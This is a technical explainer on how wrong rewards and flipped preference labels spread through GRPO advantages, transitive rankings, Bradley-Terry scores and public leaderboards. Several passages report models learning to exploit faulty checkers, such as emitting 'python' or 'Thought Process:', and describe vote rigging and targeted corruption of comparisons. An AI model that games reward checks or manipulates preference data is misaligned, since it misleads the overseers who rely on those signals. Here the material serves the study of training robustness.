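Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained small Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. Replacing two of the eight responses with deliberately wrong ones raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 31.5 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for the 4-billion one. They also tried adding two imaginary zero rewards when calculating advantages, which gives every right response an advantage of +0.5 without any real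 wrong response to contrast it with. The larger model then scored 32.9, lower than before any training. So the contrast has to reflect a real difference between responses, and the contrast created by a false positive in an all-wrong group does not.

### Separating the mean from the standard deviation

The group's mean and standard deviation affect the clean responses differently. Dr. GRPO isolates the effect of the mean because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the half-right group, its advantages start at +0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for incorrect ones. One false positive lowers every clean response's advantage by 0.125, or 1/G, and raises the misjudged response's advantage by 0.875.

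The shift in the mean also accounts for most of the change under ordinary GRPO. In units of the original standard deviation, it moves the clean advantages from ±1 to +0.75 and −1.25. Dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation then makes them 3% larger in magnitude, at +0.77 and −1.29.

A shift of 0.125 is smaller than ordinary sampling variation. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the mean reward of eight responses has a standard deviation of 0.18 across groups, even with a perfect grader. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, even in clean groups, the average advantage is a biased estimate of how good a response is once training discards groups with identical rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

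Errors can also affect every reward at once, as when a judge gives slightly unreliable scores. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models this case by adding independent Gaussian noise to each score and examines when the centred reward keeps its correct sign. Subtracting the mean spreads this noise only weakly between responses. The noise in each centred reward has $1 - 1/G$ times its original variance. In a group of eight, seven eighths of that remaining variance comes from the response's own error and one eighth from the other seven errors combined.

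If the noise is as large as the group's true spread, a response one standard deviation from the mean gets the wrong sign about 14% of the time. The paper calls this kind of estimate optimistic because most responses are closer to the mean, so their signs flip more often.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a group's update counts relative to other groups, but not the update's direction, because it multiplies all the group's advantages by the same positive number. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for 0/1 rewards, the group's averaged update is the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of accepted responses and that of rejected ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the variance.

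In an all-wrong group of eight with one false positive, the multiplier is 0.33 under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and 0.11 under Dr. GRPO, which does not. In a half-right group, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25. The spurious group therefore counts for 66% as much as a half-right group under GRPO and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. The division increases the false positive's relative weight by only about half, a factor of 1.51, which is the bound that *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives for groups of eight.

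The bound grows with group size, from 2.1 for groups of 16 to 4.0 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. If all 64 responses are wrong but one is marked correct, that false positive gets an advantage of +7.94 and each of the others gets −0.13. GRPO then averages over the group, so the false positive has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.33 in a group of eight. Each error therefore does less harm in a larger group, although larger groups contain more errors at the same error rate.

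### An extreme reward

Reward models usually give scores on an open-ended scale, and one very wrong score can do something that a 0/1 error cannot. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, describe the effect in their Proposition 2.1. For any group, the advantages add up to zero, and none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. If the error $\Delta$ in one reward grows without limit while the others stay fixed, then

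$$A_j \to \text{sign}(\Delta)\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_i \to -\frac{\text{sign}(\Delta)}{\sqrt{G-1}} \quad \text{for every clean response } i.$$

The advantages of two clean responses differ by $(r_i - r_k)/s_\Delta$. As the error in the corrupted reward grows, $s_\Delta$ grows while the numerator stays fixed, so the difference goes to zero. The advantages stay bounded, but they no longer distinguish good clean responses from bad ones.

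For example, suppose eight responses deserve rewards of 1 to 8, and the reward model badly overrates the worst one.

| Reward given to the worst response | Its advantage | Best clean response | Worst clean response | Gap between the clean two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −1.53 | +1.53 | −1.09 | 2.62 |
| 11 | +1.93 | +0.83 | −1.38 | 2.20 |
| 101 | +2.64 | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.19 |
| Limit | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

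The wrong reward raises the group's mean above 8, the reward of the best clean response, so that response's advantage becomes negative. It also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap between the clean responses' advantages.

Li, Tian and colleagues took 5,000 groups of 16 responses, already scored by a reward model, and altered one score in each group without retraining. An error of four standard deviations of the overall score distribution shrank the differences among clean advantages to 14.5% of their original size, and an error of sixteen shrank them to 3.6%. Replacing only the mean with a robust estimate did not help at the larger error, where the differences shrank to 3.5%. The researchers therefore also limit how much an extreme score can affect the scale.

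Scores varied much less within a group than across the whole dataset, so an error of four overall standard deviations was about 28 times the typical spread of a group. By the variance formula, even an error of one overall standard deviation would roughly halve the clean differences in a typical group.

The proposition's limit requires unbounded rewards. With 0/1 checks, $\Delta$ can only be 1 or −1, and the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5, so the advantages of a right and a wrong clean response always differ by at least 2. In the half-right group, the false positive slightly widens this gap, from 2 to 2.07. An all-wrong group with one false positive does have exactly the limiting values, +2.65 and −0.38, but its seven clean responses already had equal rewards, so the false positive removes no difference between them.

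A bounded scale alone doesn't give the same protection. If seven responses deserve scores between 0.50 and 0.52 and the eighth wrongly gets 1, the error is still much larger than the spread of the other scores. Checks that give only 0 or 1 avoid this because any two unequal rewards differ by 1, which is also the largest possible error.

### Groups of two

With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the reward difference. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half their distance apart. So

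$$A_1 = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)/2}{|r_1 - r_2|/2} = \text{sign}(r_1 - r_2), \qquad A_2 = -A_1.$$

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

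When two responses in a group of two have different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes their advantages +1 and −1, so an error of any size has no effect unless it changes their order. Reversing the order swaps the two advantages. If a judge mistakenly scores two nearly equal responses 0.50 and 0.51 instead of 0.51 and 0.50, each advantage changes by 2. Without the division, each would change by 0.01.

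This makes GRPO with graded rewards resemble training on hard pairwise labels, where mislabeling a near-tie counts as much as a serious mistake. With 0/1 rewards, reversing a pair takes two wrong rewards. A single wrong reward either creates a difference between two responses that should have tied or turns a real difference into a tie.

### Rewards from pairwise judging

Some developers combine GRPO with pairwise comparisons. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. If the judge wrongly prefers image B to image A, both images' rewards change before GRPO computes any advantage. In a group of eight, each image has seven comparisons, so A's reward falls by 1/7 and B's rises by 1/7.

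A wrong comparison raises one response's reward and lowers another's by the same amount, so the group mean does not move. The other responses' advantages change only if the standard deviation changes. Suppose eight responses form a strict order and the judge makes one mistake, preferring the worst to the best. The best response's advantage falls from +1.53 to +1.29, the worst's rises from −1.53 to −1.29, and the other six grow in magnitude by 18% without changing sign. The cosine similarity between the resulting update and the correct one is 0.99.

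The same mistake does much more damage when the responses are closely matched. Suppose four responses have four wins each and the other four have three, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the judge wrongly reverses a four-win response's victory over a three-win response, those two swap advantages and the other six don't change. The cosine falls to 0.5. One win changes a response's advantage by 2 in this group, compared with 0.44 in the strictly ordered one, because the standard deviation is much smaller.

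Win rates also connect GRPO with the all-pairs decomposition, because a response's number of wins minus the group average equals its push under the all-pairs loss when all scores are equal. If a judge wrongly prefers one bad response in all seven of its comparisons, the cosine is 0.33, the same as for an all-pairs list of eight with the worst response ranked first. Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean, before any division by the standard deviation, amplifies within-group win rates by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, a 14% increase in a group of eight, because one response's win is always another's loss.

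Judges often favour an item because of its position, and judging each pair twice with the order swapped reduces this error. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) found that every judge it tested on one image benchmark favoured the image shown first. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) treats a pair as tied when the two orders give different winners. If a tie counts as half a win, a judge that follows only position changes each reward by 1/14 instead of 1/7.

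Win rates also limit the influence of extreme scores. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* shows that adding a candidate that loses every comparison barely changes the original responses' advantages, provided that the candidate does not affect the other judgments and GRPO normalizes over the original responses only. Each original response gains one win. With raw scores, the lower a terrible candidate in the group scored, the more it could increase the standard deviation.

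An ablation in *Pref-GRPO* suggests that the size of score differences matters in training. It kept the same scoring model but converted the scores into win rates, which preserve any mistake about which image is better but discard the size of the difference. With win rates, the images drifted much less towards a dark style that the scoring model overrated.

### Removing the standard deviation in practice

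In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without dividing by the standard deviation. Both runs used 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and scores from a reward model.

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
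| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, distinct responses | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Their explanation treats a reward as true quality plus noise. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, but the division makes that spread as large as it is on a prompt where quality really differs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and true quality varies by 1 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another. Without the division, the second prompt has about a tenth of the influence of the first. The division gives them equal influence, even though almost all of the spread in the second prompt's scores is noise.

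In mathematics, where the checker gave 0/1 rewards, removing the division made little difference, which is consistent with the bound of 1.51 for groups of eight. The experiment with the reward model is indirect evidence about corruption. Nobody added known errors or measured how noisy the scores were, each setting had one training run, and removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates. The benefit also varied by benchmark. With the paper's proposed diversity reward, removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2% but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 69.7% to 68.8%.

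*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reported similarly mixed results with fractional rewards. One Llama model trained on averaged rewards with the division diverged after about 850 steps, moving far from its starting behaviour. Another model trained normally once the experimenters also controlled the length of its answers.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards often find modest losses, although the worked cases suggest that wrong rewards should be dangerous, especially on hard questions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs, using groups of 16 and rewarding each program for the share of its three unit tests that it passed. They corrupted the test results in four ways, then evaluated the trained models with the correct tests. The table gives the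 best score on 90 validation problems at a noise rate of 10%.

| What each random error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Corrupting whole groups lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while corrupting individual responses or results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most noisy settings were run only once or twice, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

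The formula for the advantage explains why whole-group errors are mild. Flipping every result in a group changes each reward $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one. At 20% noise, the average advantage therefore keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. In the main series of Qwen3 8B runs, the average late score stayed within 1 point of clean training up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%. The best score fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%. The small differences are less than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

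These whole-group results say little about how one wrong reward affects clean responses, because a flipped group contains no clean responses. Whole-group flips also avoid the worst case. If every program fails every test, flipping all the results makes every program pass, and the advantages are still zero. (Plesner and colleagues left a separate penalty for missing code unchanged, so this applies only to groups without that penalty.)

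The rows for individual responses are more relevant to how one wrong reward affects the rest of its group. When each response has a 10% chance of corruption, 81% of groups of 16 contain at least one corrupted response, compared with 10% of groups under whole-group corruption. A loss of about 4 points is modest given that most groups contained an error.

Averaging over many groups probably explains much of this tolerance. In the all-wrong group with one false positive, if each of the eight responses is equally likely to be accepted by mistake, each has a one-in-eight chance of receiving +2.65 and a seven-in-eight chance of receiving −0.38. These average to zero, so the error makes the individual update noisier but does not push training in any consistent direction.

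More generally, suppose a checker accepts wrong responses at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, independently of anything else about them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, explain that the expected reward after subtracting the mean is the correct one multiplied by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Errors of 10% in each direction leave 80% of the signal. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning slows as $J$ falls, stops when $J$ reaches zero, and reverses when $J$ is negative. The formula is exact only without division by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

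Slower learning can still produce a worse model when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In the experiments on noise-corrected GRPO, random flips lowered the uncorrected baseline's score by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, although part of that drop may come from an unusual training setup.

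Errors don't average out when they favour a recognisable kind of response. Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers that contain a particular phrase. In each group where every answer is wrong and only one contains the phrase, that response gets the +2.65 advantage, so the model learns to use the phrase more often. Once all eight responses contain the phrase and pass, every advantage is zero, and nothing in the group pushes the model back towards solving the problem.

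Gupta and Joshi review experiments that show this kind of collapse. In one, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, where a language model judged the answers, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with language model judges. With a small judge, the model's validation score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the score peaked at 0.871. These were single runs, and the judges differed in more than their error rates.

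A wrong answer key is another error that averaging does not remove. Suppose four of eight responses are right, two give the wrong answer listed in the key, and two give other wrong answers. The checker rewards only the two that match the key. They get +1.73, and all the others get −0.58, including the four right responses, which should have received +1. One wrong annotation has made six rewards wrong, and the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one is −0.58. The error recurs whenever training returns to that question.

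Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied such errors by training a mathematics model on its own wrong answers. They first checked a dataset that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong, and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After they removed those, training on wrong answers alone scored 8 to 10 points below training on clean data. With less noise the loss was smaller, about 1.5 points at 10%. In a separate task, writing database queries, human annotation errors lowered scores by 5 to 12 points across five models.

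Zhu and Kang also tried Dr. GRPO and DAPO on data with half the answers wrong. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO, and both finished more than 3 points below training on clean data on the main benchmark. This fits the worked example. Without the division, the two responses that match the key still get +0.75 and the four right ones still get −0.25, because the rewards themselves are wrong.

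## How far does an error travel through implied comparisons?

A wrong judgment can also affect pairs that nobody judged. If a training pipeline assumes transitivity, it may add implied comparisons to the data, and some of them will be derived from the wrong judgment. Fitted scores have a similar effect without adding data. Once a model has scores for A and B, it predicts how often A beats B, even if annotators only compared each of them with C.

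### One wrong link

Suppose annotators compare each of nine responses only with its neighbours in quality: the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Eight correct judgments form a chain that, by transitivity, implies the order of all 36 pairs. The full set of judged and implied comparisons is called the transitive closure.

Reversing the link between the fourth and fifth responses makes the fifth beat the fourth, which is the only false comparison in the closure. The top four responses are still in the right order, and so are the bottom five, but no chain of wins leads from the top group to the bottom group any more. Of the original 36 pairs, 16 are therefore still right, one is wrong and the other 19 are missing. Reversing the link at either end of the chain removes only seven comparisons.

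A false link between two separate chains does far more harm. Suppose four good responses form one chain and five worse ones form another. An annotator compares the worst response in the worse chain with the best response in the better chain, and wrongly prefers the first. By transitivity, everything in the worse chain is now ranked above everything in the better chain. This produces 20 false comparisons, one made by the annotator and 19 implied. For chains of length $p$ and $q$, the same mistake produces $p \times q$ false comparisons.

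Both cases follow from one rule. If X beats Y, then X and everything above it beat Y and everything below it. The number of comparisons implied by labeling X above Y is therefore the number of items at or above X times the number at or below Y. After the reversal in the first example, nothing ranks above the fifth response and nothing ranks below the fourth, so the false label implies no comparisons beyond itself.

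The rule also means that right and wrong answers to the same question can add very different numbers of pairs. In the two-chain example, the wrong answer added 20 false pairs, but the correct one would have added only one true pair. Had the annotator instead compared the worst of the good responses with the best of the bad ones, a correct answer would have added 20 true pairs and a wrong one a single false pair. An attacker would prefer to corrupt the first comparison, but honest mistakes are more likely in the second because the two responses are closer in quality.

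The false link creates a contradiction only if a second link connects the chains. If a correct label already places the better chain above the worse one, the false link closes a cycle, and transitivity then implies both orders for every pair. A program can detect this contradiction, but the cycle alone doesn't show which label is wrong.

### Sorting with one wrong answer

Sorting algorithms reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which comparisons to request. Binary insertion sort adds one item at a time to a ranked list. It compares the new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where the item belongs, and so on. In a list of 15, four comparisons determine the new item's place and imply its order relative to all 15.

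Suppose the new item is better than all 15 items in the list, but the annotator gets the first comparison wrong. The search moves to the bottom half. Every later answer is correct, so the item rises to the top of that half, directly below the eighth item. It is now ninth instead of first, and eight of its 15 pairs are reversed. If only the second answer is wrong, the item drops four places. If only the third is wrong, it drops two places, and if only the fourth is wrong, it drops one.

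An early mistake can move an item by half the list, but only if the item belongs at the far end. An item that belongs next to the middle moves by a single place. If all 16 places are equally likely, a wrong first answer reverses 4.5 pairs on average, and a wrong second, third or fourth answer reverses 2.5, 1.5 or 1. An annotator who errs at random on 1% of answers would therefore reverse about 0.63% of the new item's pairs, slightly less than the error rate of the answers themselves. However, all the wrong pairs from one mistake contain the same item.

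This calculation assumes that the list was in the right order beforehand. A misplaced item can cause later ones to be misplaced even when every later answer is correct. If the best item sits in the middle of the list, each new item compared with it first will lose and go to the bottom half.

More careful algorithms limit how far errors displace items. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Penna, 2025) studies errors that recur every time the same comparison is repeated. Such errors make a perfect order impossible, but if the error rate is below 25%, the paper's algorithm places each of $n$ items within a distance proportional to $\log n$ of its true position, with high probability.

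Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots. Their method, LiRE, ranks short segments of robot movement by binary insertion and trains on all the pairs that the ranking implies. Each judgment yielded about 11 pairs. On a lever-pulling task, 500 correct judgments gave a success rate of 95.7%, compared with 70.2% from the same number of judgments on independent pairs.

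They then flipped each judgment with a probability of up to 30%. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of the independent pairs, and on the lever task LiRE with 30% noise still beat independent pairs without noise. Implied comparisons spread errors in this experiment, but the correct information they spread had a larger effect. However, the setup was fairly tolerant of errors. Segments of similar quality could tie, which left only about nine distinct levels in each list, and the noise was random rather than aimed at the comparisons that would spread errors furthest.

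### How fitted scores respond to one flipped result

Most preference training doesn't add implied comparisons to the data. It fits scores, and the scores then imply a probability for every pair. To see how one error changes those scores, suppose annotators compare items $i$ and $j$ a total of $m_{ij}$ times, and $i$ wins $Y_{ij}$ of them. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left[ Y_{ij}(s_i - s_j) - m_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{s_i - s_j}\right) \right].$$

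Its derivative with respect to $s_i$ is the number of comparisons item $i$ won minus the number expected from the scores. At the best fit, these two numbers are equal for every item.

If one result changes from "$a$ beat $b$" to "$b$ beat $a$", item $a$ has one win fewer, $b$ has one more, and every other record stays the same. At the old scores, the derivative is −1 for $a$, +1 for $b$ and zero for everything else, so the first training step moves only those two scores. But once they move, the expected wins of the items compared with $a$ and $b$ no longer match their actual wins. Those items' scores then have to move too, followed by their opponents' scores, until every item's expected wins match its actual wins again.

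The total effect depends on how strongly each pair's results hold its two scores in place. That strength is

$$w_{ij} = m_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij}),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the fitted probability that $i$ beats $j$. Put $-w_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $L$, and put each item's total weight on the diagonal. This matrix is the weighted graph Laplacian. To first order, the vector of score changes $\delta$ satisfies

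$$L\,\delta = -(e_a - e_b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = -L^{\dagger}(e_a - e_b),$$

where $e_a$ has a 1 in position $a$ and zeros elsewhere. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so $L$ has no ordinary inverse. The symbol $L^\dagger$ stands for the inverse restricted to changes that add up to zero.

The same equation describes an electrical network. Each compared pair is a wire with conductance $w_{ij}$. Flipping the result corresponds to feeding one unit of current in at $b$ and drawing it out at $a$, and the score changes are the resulting voltages. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses this analogy to study how accurately the model ranks items.

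In the circuit analogy, the change in the gap between $a$ and $b$ equals the effective resistance between them, which falls when wires are added or made more conductive. Every voltage in the network lies between the voltages at the two terminals, so to first order no other pair's gap can change by more than the misjudged pair's does.

### Bridges and dense graphs

A bridge is an edge whose removal would split the graph in two. Current flows only through the bridge, so all items on the same side have the same voltage. Each side therefore shifts as a block relative to the other.

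Suppose two groups of items are connected only by ten comparisons between $a$ and $b$, of which $a$ won seven. The fitted gap between $a$ and $b$ is $\log(7/3) = 0.85$ logits, the unit of Bradley-Terry scores. Flipping one of $a$'s wins reduces the gap to $\log(6/4) = 0.41$. Every item in $a$'s group drops by 0.44 relative to every item in $b$'s group, while the gaps within each group stay the same. If each group has 20 items, one wrong label changes the predictions for 400 pairs, 399 of which nobody compared.

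The opposite case is a complete graph, in which annotators compare every pair equally often. If all $n$ items have equal scores and each pair has $m$ comparisons, the Laplacian gives

$$\delta_a = -\frac{4}{mn}, \qquad \delta_b = +\frac{4}{mn}, \qquad \delta_k = 0 \text{ for every other item } k.$$

To first order, the scores of third items don't change, because each one's loss against $b$ cancels its gain against $a$. This matches the earlier result for the all-pairs loss, where moving the worst of four responses to first place in one of $n$ rankings raised its score by $3/n$. That error flips three pairs, and each flip adds $4/(4n) = 1/n$ to the score.

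A complete graph usually has more comparisons than a chain, so part of its advantage is more data. The table controls for this by comparing four ways of dividing the same 144 judgments among nine items with equal fitted scores. For each, it shows the first-order effect of flipping one judgment.

| Comparisons made | Judgments per compared pair | Change in the misjudged gap | Changes in other gaps |
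|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours, middle link flipped | 18 | 0.22 | 19 pairs, by 0.22 each |
| One item against each of the others | 18 | 0.22 | 7 pairs, by 0.22 each |
| Ring (a chain with its ends joined) | 16 | 0.22 | 35 pairs, by 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Every pair | 4 | 0.22 | 14 pairs, by 0.11 each |

The misjudged gap changes by the same amount in all four designs. In any connected network, conductance times effective resistance, summed over all the wires, equals $n - 1$. When every wire is alike, the resistance between a wire's ends therefore depends only on the number of items, $n$, and the total conductance. The layout does determine how many other pairs move with the misjudged one.

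The chain is the worst of the four when the error falls in the middle. This matters because a developer with a ranking may not train on all its pairs. *TPO* (2024), which trains language models on ranked lists, includes two DPO baselines that use only some of each list's pairs. The first pairs the best response with each of the others, and the second pairs only neighbours in the ranking. Every edge in both designs is a bridge, but an error in the first can move only one response relative to the rest.

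When a comparison graph falls between a bridge and a balanced complete graph, a third item's score moves more closely with whichever member of the pair it is more strongly connected to. Suppose A, B and C have equal fitted scores, and annotators compared A with B ten times, B with C ten times, and A with C ninety times. Flipping one of A's wins over B to a loss lowers A by 0.21 and C by 0.19, both relative to B. C falls even though none of its own comparisons changed, because its ninety comparisons with A hold its score close to A's.

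These examples all use the ordinary pairwise loss. An error spreads beyond its own pair whenever the items in that pair also appear in other comparisons, because training fits a single score for each item to all of its comparisons. Replacing a listwise or groupwise objective with a pairwise loss therefore doesn't confine an error to one pair.

### Strong preferences make weak links

Comparisons between two items carry little weight when one item almost always wins, since $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. One hundred comparisons at even odds have a total weight of 25, but one hundred split 99 to 1 have a total weight of only 0.99. The fitted gap between the two items is then easy to change, and so is anything that depends on it.

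Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examine this problem through probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating B are the odds of A beating C multiplied by the odds of C beating B:

$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1 - p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{1 - p_{AC}} \times \frac{p_{CB}}{1 - p_{CB}}.$$

Suppose A beats C with probability 0.99, and C beats B with probability 0.01. The odds are 99 and 1/99, so A and B are evenly matched. If the first probability falls by one percentage point, to 0.98, its odds fall to 49, and the probability that A beats B falls by 17 points, to 0.33, even though annotators never saw A paired with B.

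If the 0.99 comes from 99 wins in 100 comparisons, recording one win as a loss is enough to lower it to 0.98. If A and C had each won 50, and C and B were also evenly matched, the same error would have lowered A's implied probability of beating B from 0.50 to 0.49.

The error doesn't grow in score units, though. A falls by 0.70 logits relative to both C and B because the link between A and C is a bridge. That shift changes a probability near one half much more than a probability near 1, which it barely affects. Xu and Kankanhalli's result therefore concerns predictions rather than scores, and it applies most when strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

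They prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit. For any number $M$, there is some combination of probabilities at which the implied probability changes more than $M$ times as fast as the judged one. The proof covers any pairwise model in which the probability depends only on the score difference, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as that difference grows, and treats the two items symmetrically.

A second theorem compares Bradley-Terry with Plackett-Luce rankings of three or more items. For every sensitivity level $M$ above 1, the region of probabilities where the output is that sensitive is larger for Bradley-Terry. At $M = 2$, the formulas give an area of 0.074 for Bradley-Terry and less than 0.042 for Plackett-Luce. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust.

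That conclusion is hard to apply to training, because the theorem compares different quantities for the two models. It measures how the probability of one pairwise outcome responds to that of another under Bradley-Terry, but how the probability of one whole ranking responds to that of another under Plackett-Luce. Given the same scores, both models assign the same probability to A ranking above B, so the fall from 0.50 to 0.33 would be identical under Plackett-Luce. The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the model exactly, and it counts every combination of probabilities equally, however rarely it occurs in real data.

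The same paper tests whether language models trained with DPO show this sensitivity. The researchers built datasets of questions about which of two animals the model preferred, with each pair drawn from a dog, a cat and a bird. In each dataset, 99% of the examples comparing the first animal with the second favoured the first. Among examples comparing the second with the third, the share favouring the second varied across datasets from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. No example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each dataset, then asked each trained model about the missing pair 200 times.

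The learned preference on the missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B-alpha, a second model, behaved similarly. When the first two animals were evenly matched in the data, the preferences changed more gradually. These results support the general claim that DPO creates implied preferences and that strong preferences can make them unstable. They fit the formula less well, because some sharp changes occurred outside the regions where it predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the models' existing biases or optimisation difficulties may be responsible.

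Strong preferences are common in at least some reward models. On 8,552 pairs from HH-RLHF, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model gave one response more than a 90% chance of winning in 57% of cases. A smaller reward model, based on DeBERTa, did so in 18%. In an example the researchers constructed with the Nemotron model, rewording a good response lowered its probability of beating one bad response only slightly, from 99.9% to 98.2%, but lowered its probability of beating a second bad response from 95% to 44%. Because they searched for an example that would behave this way, it shows that the problem can occur in a real model but not how often it does.

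### Measured effects on leaderboards

Public leaderboards can be used to measure directly how far one vote's effect spreads, because they fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to a large pool of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that the site still uses Bradley-Terry scores, and argues that any leaderboard built on them is vulnerable to manipulation even if its operators act in good faith.

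*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated dishonest voting on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. In one test, the target model rose five or six places even though it never appeared in a rigged match. When it appeared at the normal rate, 20,000 rigged votes raised it about ten places, so a large part of the effect didn't require any false judgment of the target.

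Min and colleagues explain this with the informal argument that, with enough votes, any new vote changes every model's score. The Laplacian supports a more limited claim, that a vote between two models can change a third model's score, though the change may be close to zero in a dense and balanced graph. Ranks are more sensitive than scores, because a model can gain a place when a competitor's score falls, even if its own score doesn't change.

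One vote should have a tiny effect on such a large leaderboard. If the 1.7 million votes were spread evenly over all pairs of models, and all the models were about equally good, flipping one vote would change the score gap between the two models compared by about 0.0003 logits. This is about a twentieth of a point on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. A few votes can change the order of two models only when their scores are nearly equal.

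That seems to have happened at the top of an earlier Chatbot Arena dataset. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, so neither compared the top two models directly.

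The Laplacian calculation explains why these votes mattered so much. Removing a result changes the scores in the same pattern as flipping it, but scaled by the result's surprise, which is one minus its fitted probability. If a strong model should beat a weak one 95% of the time, removing one of its losses has 95% of the effect of a flip, 19 times the effect of removing one of its wins. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) describes a related finding for random comparison graphs, where the main part of the error in the fitted scores is a weighted sum of these surprises.

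Huang and colleagues removed votes instead of corrupting them, and nobody knows whether the two losses they removed were mistakes. A strong language model they used as a judge rated both votes as atypical. If both votes were wrong, two errors among more than 57,000 judgments determined which model came first.

Random changes had far less effect. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other eight datasets they tested, it stayed the same every time.

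| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

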